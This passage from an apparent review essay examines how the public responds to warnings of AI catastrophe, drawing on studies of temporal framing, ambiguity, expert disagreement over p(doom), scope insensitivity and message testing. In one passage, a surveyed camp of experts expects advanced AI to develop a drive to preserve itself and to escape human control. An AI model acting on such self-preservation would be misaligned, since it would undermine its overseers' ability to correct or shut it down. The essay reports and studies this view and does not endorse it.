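Among the 111 people who passed every attention check, average concern about the distant projections was 5.86 out of 9 whether the date was fixed or uncertain. For the near projections, it was 6.33 with a fixed date and 5.88 with an uncertain one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it runs against the original finding.

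For the second attempt, Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues preregistered their analysis and invented five diseases. One, Laerosis, was said to infect 3 in every 100 adults in Africa. Participants read either that the figure would reach between 9 and 14 by 2027, or that it would reach 12 between 2025 and 2030. Each participant read about all five diseases, with the format chosen at random for each one.

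The 214 people in the analysis rated their concern at 5.78 on average when the date was uncertain and 5.73 when the outcome was. Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The answers were about eleven times as likely if the format makes no difference as under the alternative they tested, in which it does. Their first experiment gave a larger factor against an effect on concern, about 43, but that covered the format, the nearness of the date and the combination of the two together. For the format alone, the factor was 1.5 in favour of an effect, which is almost no evidence either way. The disease experiment is therefore the better reason to doubt the original result.

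Small laboratory pilot studies had also favoured the "when" format, but Sleeth-Keppler and colleagues now attribute those results to random noise. They still tell communicators that the format does no harm and that they may use it where it seems appropriate.

Framing AI catastrophe as a question of when rather than whether could do harm, because it assumes that a catastrophe will happen, which is disputed. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that basic physics alone implies at least about 1.2°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Some warming is therefore certain if emissions continue, and "when will it reach two degrees?" is a reasonable question. Nothing comparable guarantees an AI catastrophe. A campaigner who says that it is a matter of "when, not if" presents a probability of perhaps 20% as 100%.

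The slogan also misdescribes the experiments. In both formats, participants read that the seas would rise or the disease would spread, so neither format left open whether it would happen. The experiments compared uncertainty about *when* with uncertainty about *how much*. *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe* describes the original study as comparing time until impact with the *probability* of impact. That comparison would be useful for AI, but the study didn't test it.

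The two formats can carry the same information only because sea level rises gradually. If a rising line has a band of uncertainty around it, one can read the band vertically, as a range of heights in a given year, or horizontally, as a range of years for a given height. Human extinction has no such line, because it has either happened or it hasn't. But the cumulative probability of a catastrophe does rise gradually, and one can read it vertically, as the probability by a given date (the fixed-date question), or horizontally, as the date by which it reaches a given level (the fixed-probability question).

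### Waiting for a shock

Laboratory studies of people waiting for electric shocks more clearly separate uncertainty about whether a shock will come from uncertainty about when. In 1972 the psychologists Alan Monat, James Averill and Richard Lazarus published experiments in which some participants knew exactly when a shock might come and were told its chance was 5%, 50% or 100%. Others knew a shock was certain but not when it would come.

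Participants who knew the time became more aroused as it approached, whatever the probability. Those who did not know the time became calmer as they waited and increasingly turned their attention to other things. If warnings about AI work the same way, "some time this century" would encourage people to stop thinking about the danger, while a named year would make them more anxious as it drew near. Menon and Zhang looked for a different effect, since their participants answered right after reading a date and the study did not follow them as the date approached.

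But other researchers have found that people are more anxious when they don't know when something bad will happen. Holley, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty Cause Anxiety and Avoidance*, think the reason is the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. If a shock must come at one of four equally likely moments, the hazard rate is 0.25 at first, then 0.33, then 0.5, then 1. The last column of the table of yearly chances above follows the same pattern over 40 years.

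To test this, Holley and colleagues gave 42 people 50 shocks in each of two conditions. Every trial lasted up to 30 seconds. The shock tended to come early in one condition and late in the other, but during the middle 20 seconds the probability of a shock at any moment was the same in both. The hazard rate in that period was always higher in the early condition, because more of the late condition's shocks came at the end.

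Participants could then earn a cent for every second they stayed in a trial, or leave and avoid the shock. They left the early condition sooner and earned 17.8% less in it. Of the 21 asked which condition had made them more anxious, 19 chose the early one. Participants were also quicker to leave the early condition between 16 and 25 seconds into a trial, although they themselves judged a shock less likely at that point than in the late condition.

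Holley and colleagues' result doesn't flatly contradict the one from 1972, since the timing was unknown in both of their conditions. But it suggests that people's feelings while they wait depend on how the danger seems to be building. On the forecaster's 20% estimate, the chance of a catastrophe in any one year rises from 0.50% to 0.62% over four decades, which is hardly enough for anyone to notice. Only someone who assumes the catastrophe is certain to happen should feel that it is getting closer.

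Uncertainty about whether a shock will come at all can be stressful too. PsyPost reports an experiment at University College London in which people guessed whether a rock had a snake under it, which meant a shock, and learned from experience how likely a snake was. When they were most uncertain about a shock, they reported the most stress, sweated more and had wider pupils. Archy de Berker, who led the study, said that not knowing was much worse than knowing a shock was coming.

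Uncertainty in this sense is greatest at 50%, so a p(doom) of 50% should be harder to live with than one of 95%, and both should be worse than about 5%. The 1972 study found no such difference between 5%, 50% and 100%. This may be because its participants were told the odds, while the London participants, who did react to them, had to work them out over many trials. Newspaper readers are also told the odds when they read about AI catastrophe, and they can't learn them through repeated trials.

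In all of these experiments, participants waited seconds or minutes for something painful they had felt before. Nobody can stay that tense for 40 years, so the studies are less useful for predicting how worried people will be about AI than for distinguishing uncertainty about whether something will happen from uncertainty about when.

### When the probability itself is uncertain

A forecaster may also be unsure of her probability. Instead of 20%, she might say "somewhere between 1% and 39%". Researchers call this ambiguity. In its best-known demonstration, in 1961, Daniel Ellsberg asked people to imagine betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn held 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other held 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture.

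Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are betting on red or black. No single belief about the second urn can explain both choices. Preferring the first urn for red suggests they think the second has fewer than 50 red balls, and preferring it for black suggests they think the second has fewer than 50 black ones, but the two colors must add up to 100. They dislike not knowing the odds. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* gives a simpler example, in which people tend to prefer a 30% chance of a gain to a chance of between 20% and 40%.

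This suggests that a danger with a probability of "between 1% and 39%" would bother people more than one with a probability of "20%". But Ellsberg's participants were choosing between two bets that could win them something, whereas someone reading about a catastrophe in a newspaper isn't choosing between clear and unclear odds, and may find the vague estimate easier to stop thinking about.

Studies of hazards give more direct evidence. In 1997 the economist Kip Viscusi reported that people who receive two conflicting estimates of a risk lean towards the more alarming one. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* cites his study and describes work by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic, in which a range of estimates made a risk seem larger than a single figure did and people considered the upper limit the most reliable number. On this evidence, a reader who sees "1% to 39%" would behave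 as if the risk were well above the midpoint of 20%.

However, the same article reports mixed results from another group and notes that many laypeople ignore or misunderstand confidence intervals. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite evidence that a wider range gives people more room for wishful thinking, which would pull them towards the 1%. The two findings are compatible if people lean towards whichever end suits what they already want or fear. In that case, a range has no fixed effect on alarm, and researchers would have to know the audience to predict it.

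### A range from one expert, or two experts who disagree

The same range of numbers can be presented to readers as an estimate experts share or as a disagreement between them. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, Benjamin and Budescu (2018) showed people several experts' projections of sea-level rise. Some sets of projections were precise but conflicting, some were imprecise but agreeing, and some were both conflicting and imprecise. For example, two experts give precise but conflicting projections if one predicts a rise of 10 inches and the other predicts 40, whereas they give imprecise but agreeing ones if both predict a rise of between 10 and 40 inches.

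If the sea rises by 25 inches, both experts in the second pair were right and both in the first pair were wrong. People who hear experts agree on a range have to cope with what science doesn't know, while people who hear experts disagree have to decide whom to believe, and may start to wonder about the experts' motives. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions* reports that people often attribute uncertainty about the size of a risk to experts' self-interest or incompetence.

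Disagreements about p(doom) are worse in one respect, because events can hardly settle them. Suppose one expert says 1% by 2100 and another says 40%, and 2100 arrives without a catastrophe. The first expert gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 60%, so the evidence favours the first by only 1.65 to 1 (0.99/0.60), and the second could fairly say that humanity had been lucky. A catastrophe would favour the second by 40 to 1, but people might not survive to use that evidence.

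### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Forecasters might leave out their uncertainty for fear of sounding ignorant. The evidence suggests that whether it makes them sound ignorant depends on how they express it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,122 people that used short texts about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India and past global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave a single estimate of 1,484,000 people. Another added a minimum of 1,413,000 and a maximum of 1,555,000. A third said only that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows average ratings across all three topics.

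| Rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made people see the number as less certain without significantly reducing their trust in it or in the writers. The verbal caveat reduced trust in both, and its effect on trust in the number was fairly large (d = 0.75). One explanation is that the range showed how small the uncertainty was, while the caveat left people to guess its size.

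A second experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for unemployment, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". These changes had little effect on trust and no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed. People apparently paid more attention to whether the writers admitted uncertainty than to how much they admitted. The verbal caveat again lowered trust in the number, but this time not in the source.

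Later findings are broadly similar. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two studies in which admitting uncertainty without putting a figure on it reduced trust in the information more than giving a range did. Admitting uncertainty this way reduced trust in the source in only one of the studies.

Older studies of environmental health risks found more divided reactions, which an average can hide. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that ranges made a government agency seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, depending on the study, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

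The texts about unemployment and tigers described the present or the past, where a correct answer exists even if nobody knows it. Estimates of AI catastrophe are forecasts, and people seem to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. The unemployment range was also much narrower, with a top only 10% above the bottom, while the top of "1% to 39%" is 39 times the bottom. People may not take the second range as calmly as the first.

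A 2019 experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues is closer to the case of AI because it dealt with predictions. They showed forecasts of sea-level rise to a representative sample of Americans. Adding both a best case and a worst case increased trust in the scientists and acceptance of what they said, while adding only a worst case did not. The gain disappeared when participants also read that unpredictable storm surges made it impossible to know the full damage.

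Researchers who warn about AI often give a range of estimates, then add that nobody really knows how a system more intelligent than humans would behave. If Howe and colleagues' result also applies to AI, the second statement would cancel any trust gained from the first. But omitting it would be misleading, because it is probably the more important of the two.

The effect of trust also depends on what the source says. Someone who trusts a researcher will worry more if that researcher's p(doom) is 40% and less if it is near zero. Distrust could easily increase concern if readers suspect that an AI company is playing down the danger.

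### From near zero to 99%

Published estimates of p(doom) cover almost the entire scale. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, who considers it effectively zero. These are the extremes, and most AI researchers give estimates far below Yampolskiy's. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median was 5% or 10% across the different wordings of the question. A journalist who presents the two men side by side therefore shows how far experts can differ, but gives readers a poor idea of how expert views are distributed.

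To find out what explains the differences, Field surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators will always be able to switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that people may fail to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

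When experts fall into two camps, the average of their estimates can match nobody's view. If half of them put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and half put it at 39%, the mean is 20%, a figure they would all reject. The mean alone hides this disagreement. But readers who learn only that experts disagree may think the experts are guessing at random, when each camp has a consistent picture of what AI will be.

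The two camps agreed on more than the spread of their p(doom) estimates would suggest. In Field's survey, 77% thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, including at least some of the 43% who considered those risks overstated. The least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Field takes this as a sign that better explanation would help, but people who find a subject unconvincing may also read less about it. The sample is also limited, since only about one in ten of those invited replied and only around ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers.

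It is hard to predict how the public would react to a spread this wide. Disagreement may raise alarm. If people lean towards the upper estimate, as Viscusi found, a story that quotes both Yampolskiy and LeCun would worry them more than one that reports the median of 5%. They could defend this reaction as prudent, since most of us would stay off a bridge while qualified people disagreed about whether it would collapse.

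Climate researchers have a more formal version of this argument. Lewandowsky and colleagues hold that greater uncertainty about warming often means greater risk. This can happen, for example, when damage grows faster than temperature. Suppose damage is the square of warming. A rise known to be 3 degrees then does 9 units of damage. If the rise is equally likely to be 2 or 4 degrees, the average rise is still 3, but the damage is either 4 or 16 units, an average of 10.

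That reasoning doesn't carry over to p(doom). Someone who gives equal weight to an expert who says 1% and another who says 39% should expect as much harm as someone who is sure of 20%, because expected harm is proportional to the probability. As long as the average probability stays the same, uncertainty about *whether* a danger will happen can't raise the expected harm the way uncertainty about *how bad* it would be can. A reader who had heard only the 1% estimate does have reason to be more concerned when she hears the 39%, because her average has gone up.

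Disagreement may instead let people dismiss the whole subject. Someone who would rather not worry can side with LeCun at the low end of the range, or decide that nobody knows anything because estimates run from 0 to 99%. Opponents of regulation have often encouraged this response. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite research on how political and industrial lobbies used scientific uncertainty to delay action on health and environmental problems, by drawing attention only to the chance that a problem would be less serious than expected.

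In one game, groups had to invest money in a common fund to avoid a simulated climate disaster. Groups usually failed to invest enough when falling short carried a 50% chance of disaster, and did far better when the chance was 90%. At 50%, players may have hoped to be lucky, or doubted that the others would pay. If public disagreement about AI makes the danger seem less certain, it could weaken cooperation even among people who remain worried.

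The evidence for both possibilities comes from pollution, climate change, official statistics and games played for money, so applying either to AI is an inference. Neither an AI catastrophe nor the disagreement among experts about it closely resembles those cases. Many AI experts disagree about whether there is a risk at all, whereas sea-level experts disagree about a number that will eventually be measured.

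Expert disagreement also makes AI look poorly understood, which is one of the qualities that make up the "unknown risk" dimension, but that dimension is not consistently linked to alarm. People's views of science may matter more. According to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, high uncertainty affects willingness to act more among people who see science as a debate than among those who expect it to deliver absolute truth. People in the second group may not see two professors as scientists if one puts the chance of the world ending at 0% and the other at 99%.

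## Scale: human extinction against smaller and more familiar harms

A warning about AI can describe harms ranging from lost jobs to the death of everyone alive. People tend to be more concerned about AI's effects on jobs and misinformation than about extinction, even though the potential to kill many people at once is part of what makes people dread a risk. This may be partly because feelings often grow much more slowly than the number of victims.

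### Numbing to large numbers

Scope insensitivity is the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the number harmed. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) told people that migrating birds were dying in uncovered ponds of oil waste in the southwestern United States, and asked how much they would pay for nets over the ponds. Depending on the questionnaire, the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. People offered roughly the same amount in all three cases.

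Exxon hired the research team after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when the company faced a possible damages claim based on this kind of survey. A finding that people ignore the size of the harm was useful to Exxon, though one of the researchers, Kevin Boyle, says the company put no pressure on them. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, economists who use these surveys concede that such results occur but dispute how general they are. Later evidence is less clear-cut. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked what people would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway, but the main analysis in their paper, *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, did not settle whether size mattered.

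Paul Slovic offers an explanation in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, a 2007 essay on why people ignore genocide. If every life counts equally, saving a hundred lives is worth a hundred times as much as saving one. Slovic argues that our feelings grow more slowly than the number of lives, much as perceived brightness grows more slowly than actual brightness. Perceived brightness is roughly actual brightness raised to a power below 1. If the power is 0.5, a light four times as strong looks only twice as bright.

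If the same power applied to deaths, a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would feel only about 3.2 times as bad (the square root of 10) as one that killed 800 million, even though it would kill ten times as many. The power of 0.5 comes from studies of light, so this example only illustrates the shape of the curve.

Slovic also describes a pattern in which feeling peaks at one victim and then falls. In a study by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, people could contribute to treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The total cost was the same, but they gave far more to the single child. *Compassion Fade* reports that the decline can begin with the second child. Other researchers have looked for a difference between one victim and many and not found it (*The elusive power of the individual victim*).

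Kogut and Ritov also asked people to choose between helping one of the eight children and helping the other seven, and 69% chose the seven. People do care about numbers when they can compare them. Readers of an article about human extinction usually have no smaller catastrophe to compare it with, so they may be no more alarmed than if the article had predicted that one person in ten would die.

Outside the laboratory, the effect of numbers is hard to isolate. In September 2015, newspapers printed photographs of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who had drowned. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that daily donations to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees then rose 55-fold, whereas the drowning of 700 refugees the following May drew much less coverage. The number of victims may explain some of this difference, but so may the photographs and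 the months of earlier news about drowned refugees.

Most of this research is about compassion for strangers, but the reader of an extinction warning is also a potential victim. Her own chance of dying is 10% in a catastrophe that kills a random tenth of humanity and 100% in one that kills everyone. Even someone numb to other people's deaths therefore has a self-interested reason to find extinction much worse.

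There is less evidence about fear. *Negative Perception of the COVID-19 Pandemic Is Dropping* cites an analysis of news articles and social media posts, which found that words of fear and anger were more common in texts that mentioned fewer deaths. The analysis measured word choice rather than fear itself, and reports of very large death tolls may use drier, more official language.

People also respond to proportions, so extinction could alarm them more than the numbing curve implies. Slovic describes a study in which students gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 people at risk than to one that would save 150 people. Even saving 85% of the 150 got more support than saving 150 people. A figure of 98% is clearly close to the maximum, while it is hard to judge whether 150 is a lot. "All of humanity" might therefore alarm readers more than "8 billion people",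 though nobody seems to have compared the two.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but he saw a bigger one between the two wars, because only extinction also destroys humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with slightly different outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. The researchers count participants as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the last two.

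They randomly gave 1,251 British participants one of five versions of the question, then repeated the study with 855 Americans.

| Version | British people who found extinction uniquely bad | Americans who did |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It leaves people unable to have children | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
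| It kills people, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term future. They chose the zebra and infertility versions because both should provoke less feeling for the victims, leaving people freer to think about what extinction means. Both versions raised the figure in the British sample, but in the American sample the effect of the infertility version was too small to distinguish from chance.

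Of 8 billion people, the first catastrophe kills 6.4 billion, and extinction kills 1.6 billion more. Someone who gives every living person equal weight should say that the first loss is four times as great as the second. She disagrees with Parfit about whether it is a loss if future people never exist, and philosophers disagree about that too. It would therefore be a mistake to call the usual answer, that the first difference is greater, scope insensitivity.

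The reminder may have worked partly as a hint. Participants read that they should consider the long-term consequences and that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers had in mind. The utopian version is less open to this objection because it changes the facts of the scenario, and losing a wonderful future is worse.

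Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Even without a prompt, 24 of the 28 who ranked the outcomes as expected found extinction uniquely bad. The sample is small, but it suggests that the people most likely to write warnings about extinction may misjudge how others will read them. To most readers, changing "AI could kill most people" to "AI could kill everyone" makes a bad outcome somewhat worse, but a campaigner may think it transforms the message.

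That last step is an inference, because participants judged how bad the outcomes were, not how worried they felt. They also weren't told what caused the catastrophe.

### How likely extinction must be to come first

The way researchers ask about priorities can make extinction look like the public's top concern or a minor one. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 62.7% of 185 Americans surveyed in 2022 agreed that governments and society should treat lowering the risk of human extinction as their "very highest priority". The paper also reports that when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

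Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely people thought extinction was and how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority.

| Median answer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction, within 100 years (US) or this century (China) | 5% | 15% |
| Chance needed for it to be the highest priority | 30% | 40% |

For 71.4% of the Americans, the second figure was higher than the first, so by their own standard extinction was not likely enough to come first. Yet 62.7% of the same sample had agreed that it should, so at least 34% of the sample (71.4 + 62.7 − 100) must be in both groups. People can agree with a statement about extinction without putting hospitals and schools lower, which they would have to do to rank it first.

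The thresholds people give in these answers are easy to move, and moving them doesn't seem to change people's priorities. Raising a stated probability from 5% to 20% might therefore achieve more than the answers suggest, even though both figures are below the typical American's 30% threshold.

In an experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be to become society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The researchers hoped this comparison would draw attention to how much worse extinction is. The median answer for extinction was 9.5% in this group and 20% among those who had not considered the city.

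Everyone then compared extinction with five everyday issues on a scale from −3 (strongly prioritize the everyday issue) to +3 (strongly prioritize extinction). The average was 0.64 for people who had considered the city and 0.54 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even the lower threshold is far too high to be proportional to the stakes. Suppose someone thinks a 10% risk to the city deserves the highest priority. That risk amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. A threat to all 8 billion people reaches the same number at a probability of 1 in 80,000, or 0.00125%. If the same person demands 9.5% for extinction, they require a probability 7,600 times as high. They might defend their answer by saying that governments can do little about extinction. In the 2022 survey, 92.4% of people said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but that figure may include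 many who thought the reduction would be only slight.

Coleman and colleagues also tried teaching people why small probabilities of enormous harm matter, by showing them how to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson took 10 to 15 minutes and used examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. It did not change the thresholds or the priorities, but it did lower the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Perhaps the lesson made people more careful about probabilities, or the example of an unlikely eruption anchored their estimates to a low number.

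The order of the questions may matter more than either intervention. The untrained group in this last experiment averaged −0.68 on the priority scale, favouring everyday issues, while the corresponding group in the city experiment averaged +0.54, a gap of about 0.85 standard deviations. Participants in the city experiment had just imagined a risk that would kill everyone, while those in the training experiment had just estimated how likely extinction was. The two groups came from different samples, so the comparison is only suggestive.

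Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed. If so, persuading readers that extinction would be worse than they had realized might not change what they want the government to do first. None of these studies isolates AI. They include it only as one possible cause of extinction, alongside others such as nuclear war and asteroids.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

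Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing, such as reproducing social biases, spreading misinformation and creating deepfake pornography. Some add that this distraction suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call the claim that warnings distract people the distraction hypothesis, and tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

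The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar. One group read five headlines about existential risks, another five about immediate risks, and a third five about benefits. A control group read none.

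Participants then rated different outcomes of AI. The three main questions were:

- *Capability*: how likely is it that AI will cause the problem or be capable of causing it?
- *Likelihood*: how likely is the outcome within the next ten years?
- *Impact*: how significant would it be if it happened?

The first experiment used only the capability question, whose wording mixes what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi added the other two questions because they worried that people were also taking severity into account.

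Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, meaning they recorded their predictions before collecting the data. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of the 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so they also report adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard to account for the number of tests. The table compares people who read existential headlines with the control group.

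| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risk: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Existential risk: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risk: capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
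| Immediate risk: capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risk: capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risk: likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risk: likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risk: impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risk: impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. The effect was small, and its size depended on the rating scale. Ratings rose by 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 5, about 6% of the range, and by 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 10, about 3% of the range. Both results come from the same experiment, and the second is no longer statistically significant after the adjustment.

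There was no consistent sign that the existential headlines distracted people from immediate harms. If anything, they made AI seem slightly more capable of causing those harms. The best evidence for distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks in May, but it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

In the June experiment, people rated immediate risks above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally, even though existential risks include human extinction. The German public similarly judged the destruction of humanity about as negative as personal loneliness. Scope insensitivity could explain both results. But a scale that stops at 10 leaves little room to rate extinction above other serious harms,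 and respondents may have taken "significant" to mean affecting daily life.

### What the critics could still say

Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or misinformation. Critics could reply that their main worry is governments, journalists and funders, whose time and money are limited. A member of the public can rate two dangers 8 out of 10 without giving anything up, but a parliament that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. Coleman and colleagues' results show how much such trade-offs matter, since extinction looked like most people's highest priority until they had to rank it against other issues.

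Critics could also object that the published test of distraction compares people who read existential headlines with a control group who read nothing. An extinction story on a front page usually replaces another story, perhaps one about a biased hiring system. To measure the effect of that replacement, the test would need to compare people who read existential headlines with people who read headlines about immediate harms.

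The experiments also cannot rule out a slow effect. By February 2024 the public had already seen many extinction warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's statement in May 2023. If those warnings had drawn attention away from present harms, the control group would have been distracted too, and five more headlines might have had little further effect. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title in the University of Zurich's account of the study, where she says that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

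The results don't show how much scale matters, because the harms in existential headlines are bigger, later and more speculative than those in immediate ones. People may have rated existential risks as less likely partly because the likelihood question covered only ten years. In the Rethink Priorities poll, more than twice as many Americans thought human extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years as within ten.

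To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would need headlines that describe the same AI failure in the same year and differ only in the number of deaths, say from a thousand to everyone. Readers might still find the larger disaster harder to believe, so researchers would also need to ask them how likely they thought the disaster was.

### What moves people to act

A warning can be believable without persuading people to sign a petition. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages about AI would get people to act, and those about existential risk did worst. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

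They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and respondents picked the most compelling and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so they saw each message about three times on average. A message scored well if respondents often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often chose messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the abstract, it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it was last or second to last for most groups, and fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

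These scores are relative, so one theme would come last even if all 18 messages would persuade half of their readers to sign a petition. The test can therefore show only that people found existential messages less compelling than the others, which isn't enough to support Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that existential messages are ineffective. The test also didn't measure behaviour, although Trippenbach and colleagues say they wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact their representative.

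The ranking doesn't follow the size of the harm. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, did better than messages about mental health, which affects people one at a time. Three messages are very few for judging a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the result for the whole theme. Without it, people picked the remaining mental health messages as most and least compelling about equally often.

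Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in the result. The two lead researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, and the paper argues for mobilizing the public to demand AI regulation. They take extinction seriously, and they hope that campaigns about jobs and children will lead to rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The paper names jobs and children as the most promising subjects before it presents the message test, which it describes as validation.

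It also offers psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak, though it notes that nobody has directly tested these explanations on AI. One is that people avoid reminders of death. That can't be the whole explanation, because the messages about children did well, and people in focus groups connected that subject with teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Another is that people find it hard to relate extinction to their own lives. This fits the results better, and it is similar to what some people told Rethink Priorities, that AI was not a threat yet.

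The paper's polling figures show that a message can score low even when people are concerned about its subject. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The three worries are about equally common, yet the messages about them scored very differently.

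Even jobs, the most successful theme, may not move people to political action. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

The test did not measure how likely respondents thought any of the harms were. A bus driver who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% might still pick the message about jobs, because driverless buses threaten her income and she knows what she would ask a politician to do about them. She might not know what to ask for to prevent extinction.

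## Warnings outside the experiment: repetition, missed dates and real incidents

In most survey experiments, people read a single text and answer questions minutes later. In ordinary life, they may hear dozens of warnings over several years that AI could end humanity, some from people they trust and some from people they don't. Meanwhile, AI systems cause real incidents, and the dates in some older warnings pass without a catastrophe.

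Repetition alone can make a claim more believable. In 1977 the psychologists Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students judge whether trivia statements were true in three sessions, two weeks apart. The students became more confident in the repeated statements, including the false ones. But few people have strong feelings about trivia. Someone who has heard for years that AI could cause human extinction may find the claim more plausible than she did at first, or she may have learned to ignore it.

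### From one estimate to a public alarm

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues, including Slovic, proposed a framework called the social amplification of risk. They compared news of a hazard to a signal that passes through a chain of stations, such as scientists, journalists, campaigners, officials and friends. Each station can strengthen or weaken the signal. Heavy coverage, public disputes between experts and dramatic language tend to strengthen it. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as boycotts or new laws, which can spread from one company to a whole industry.

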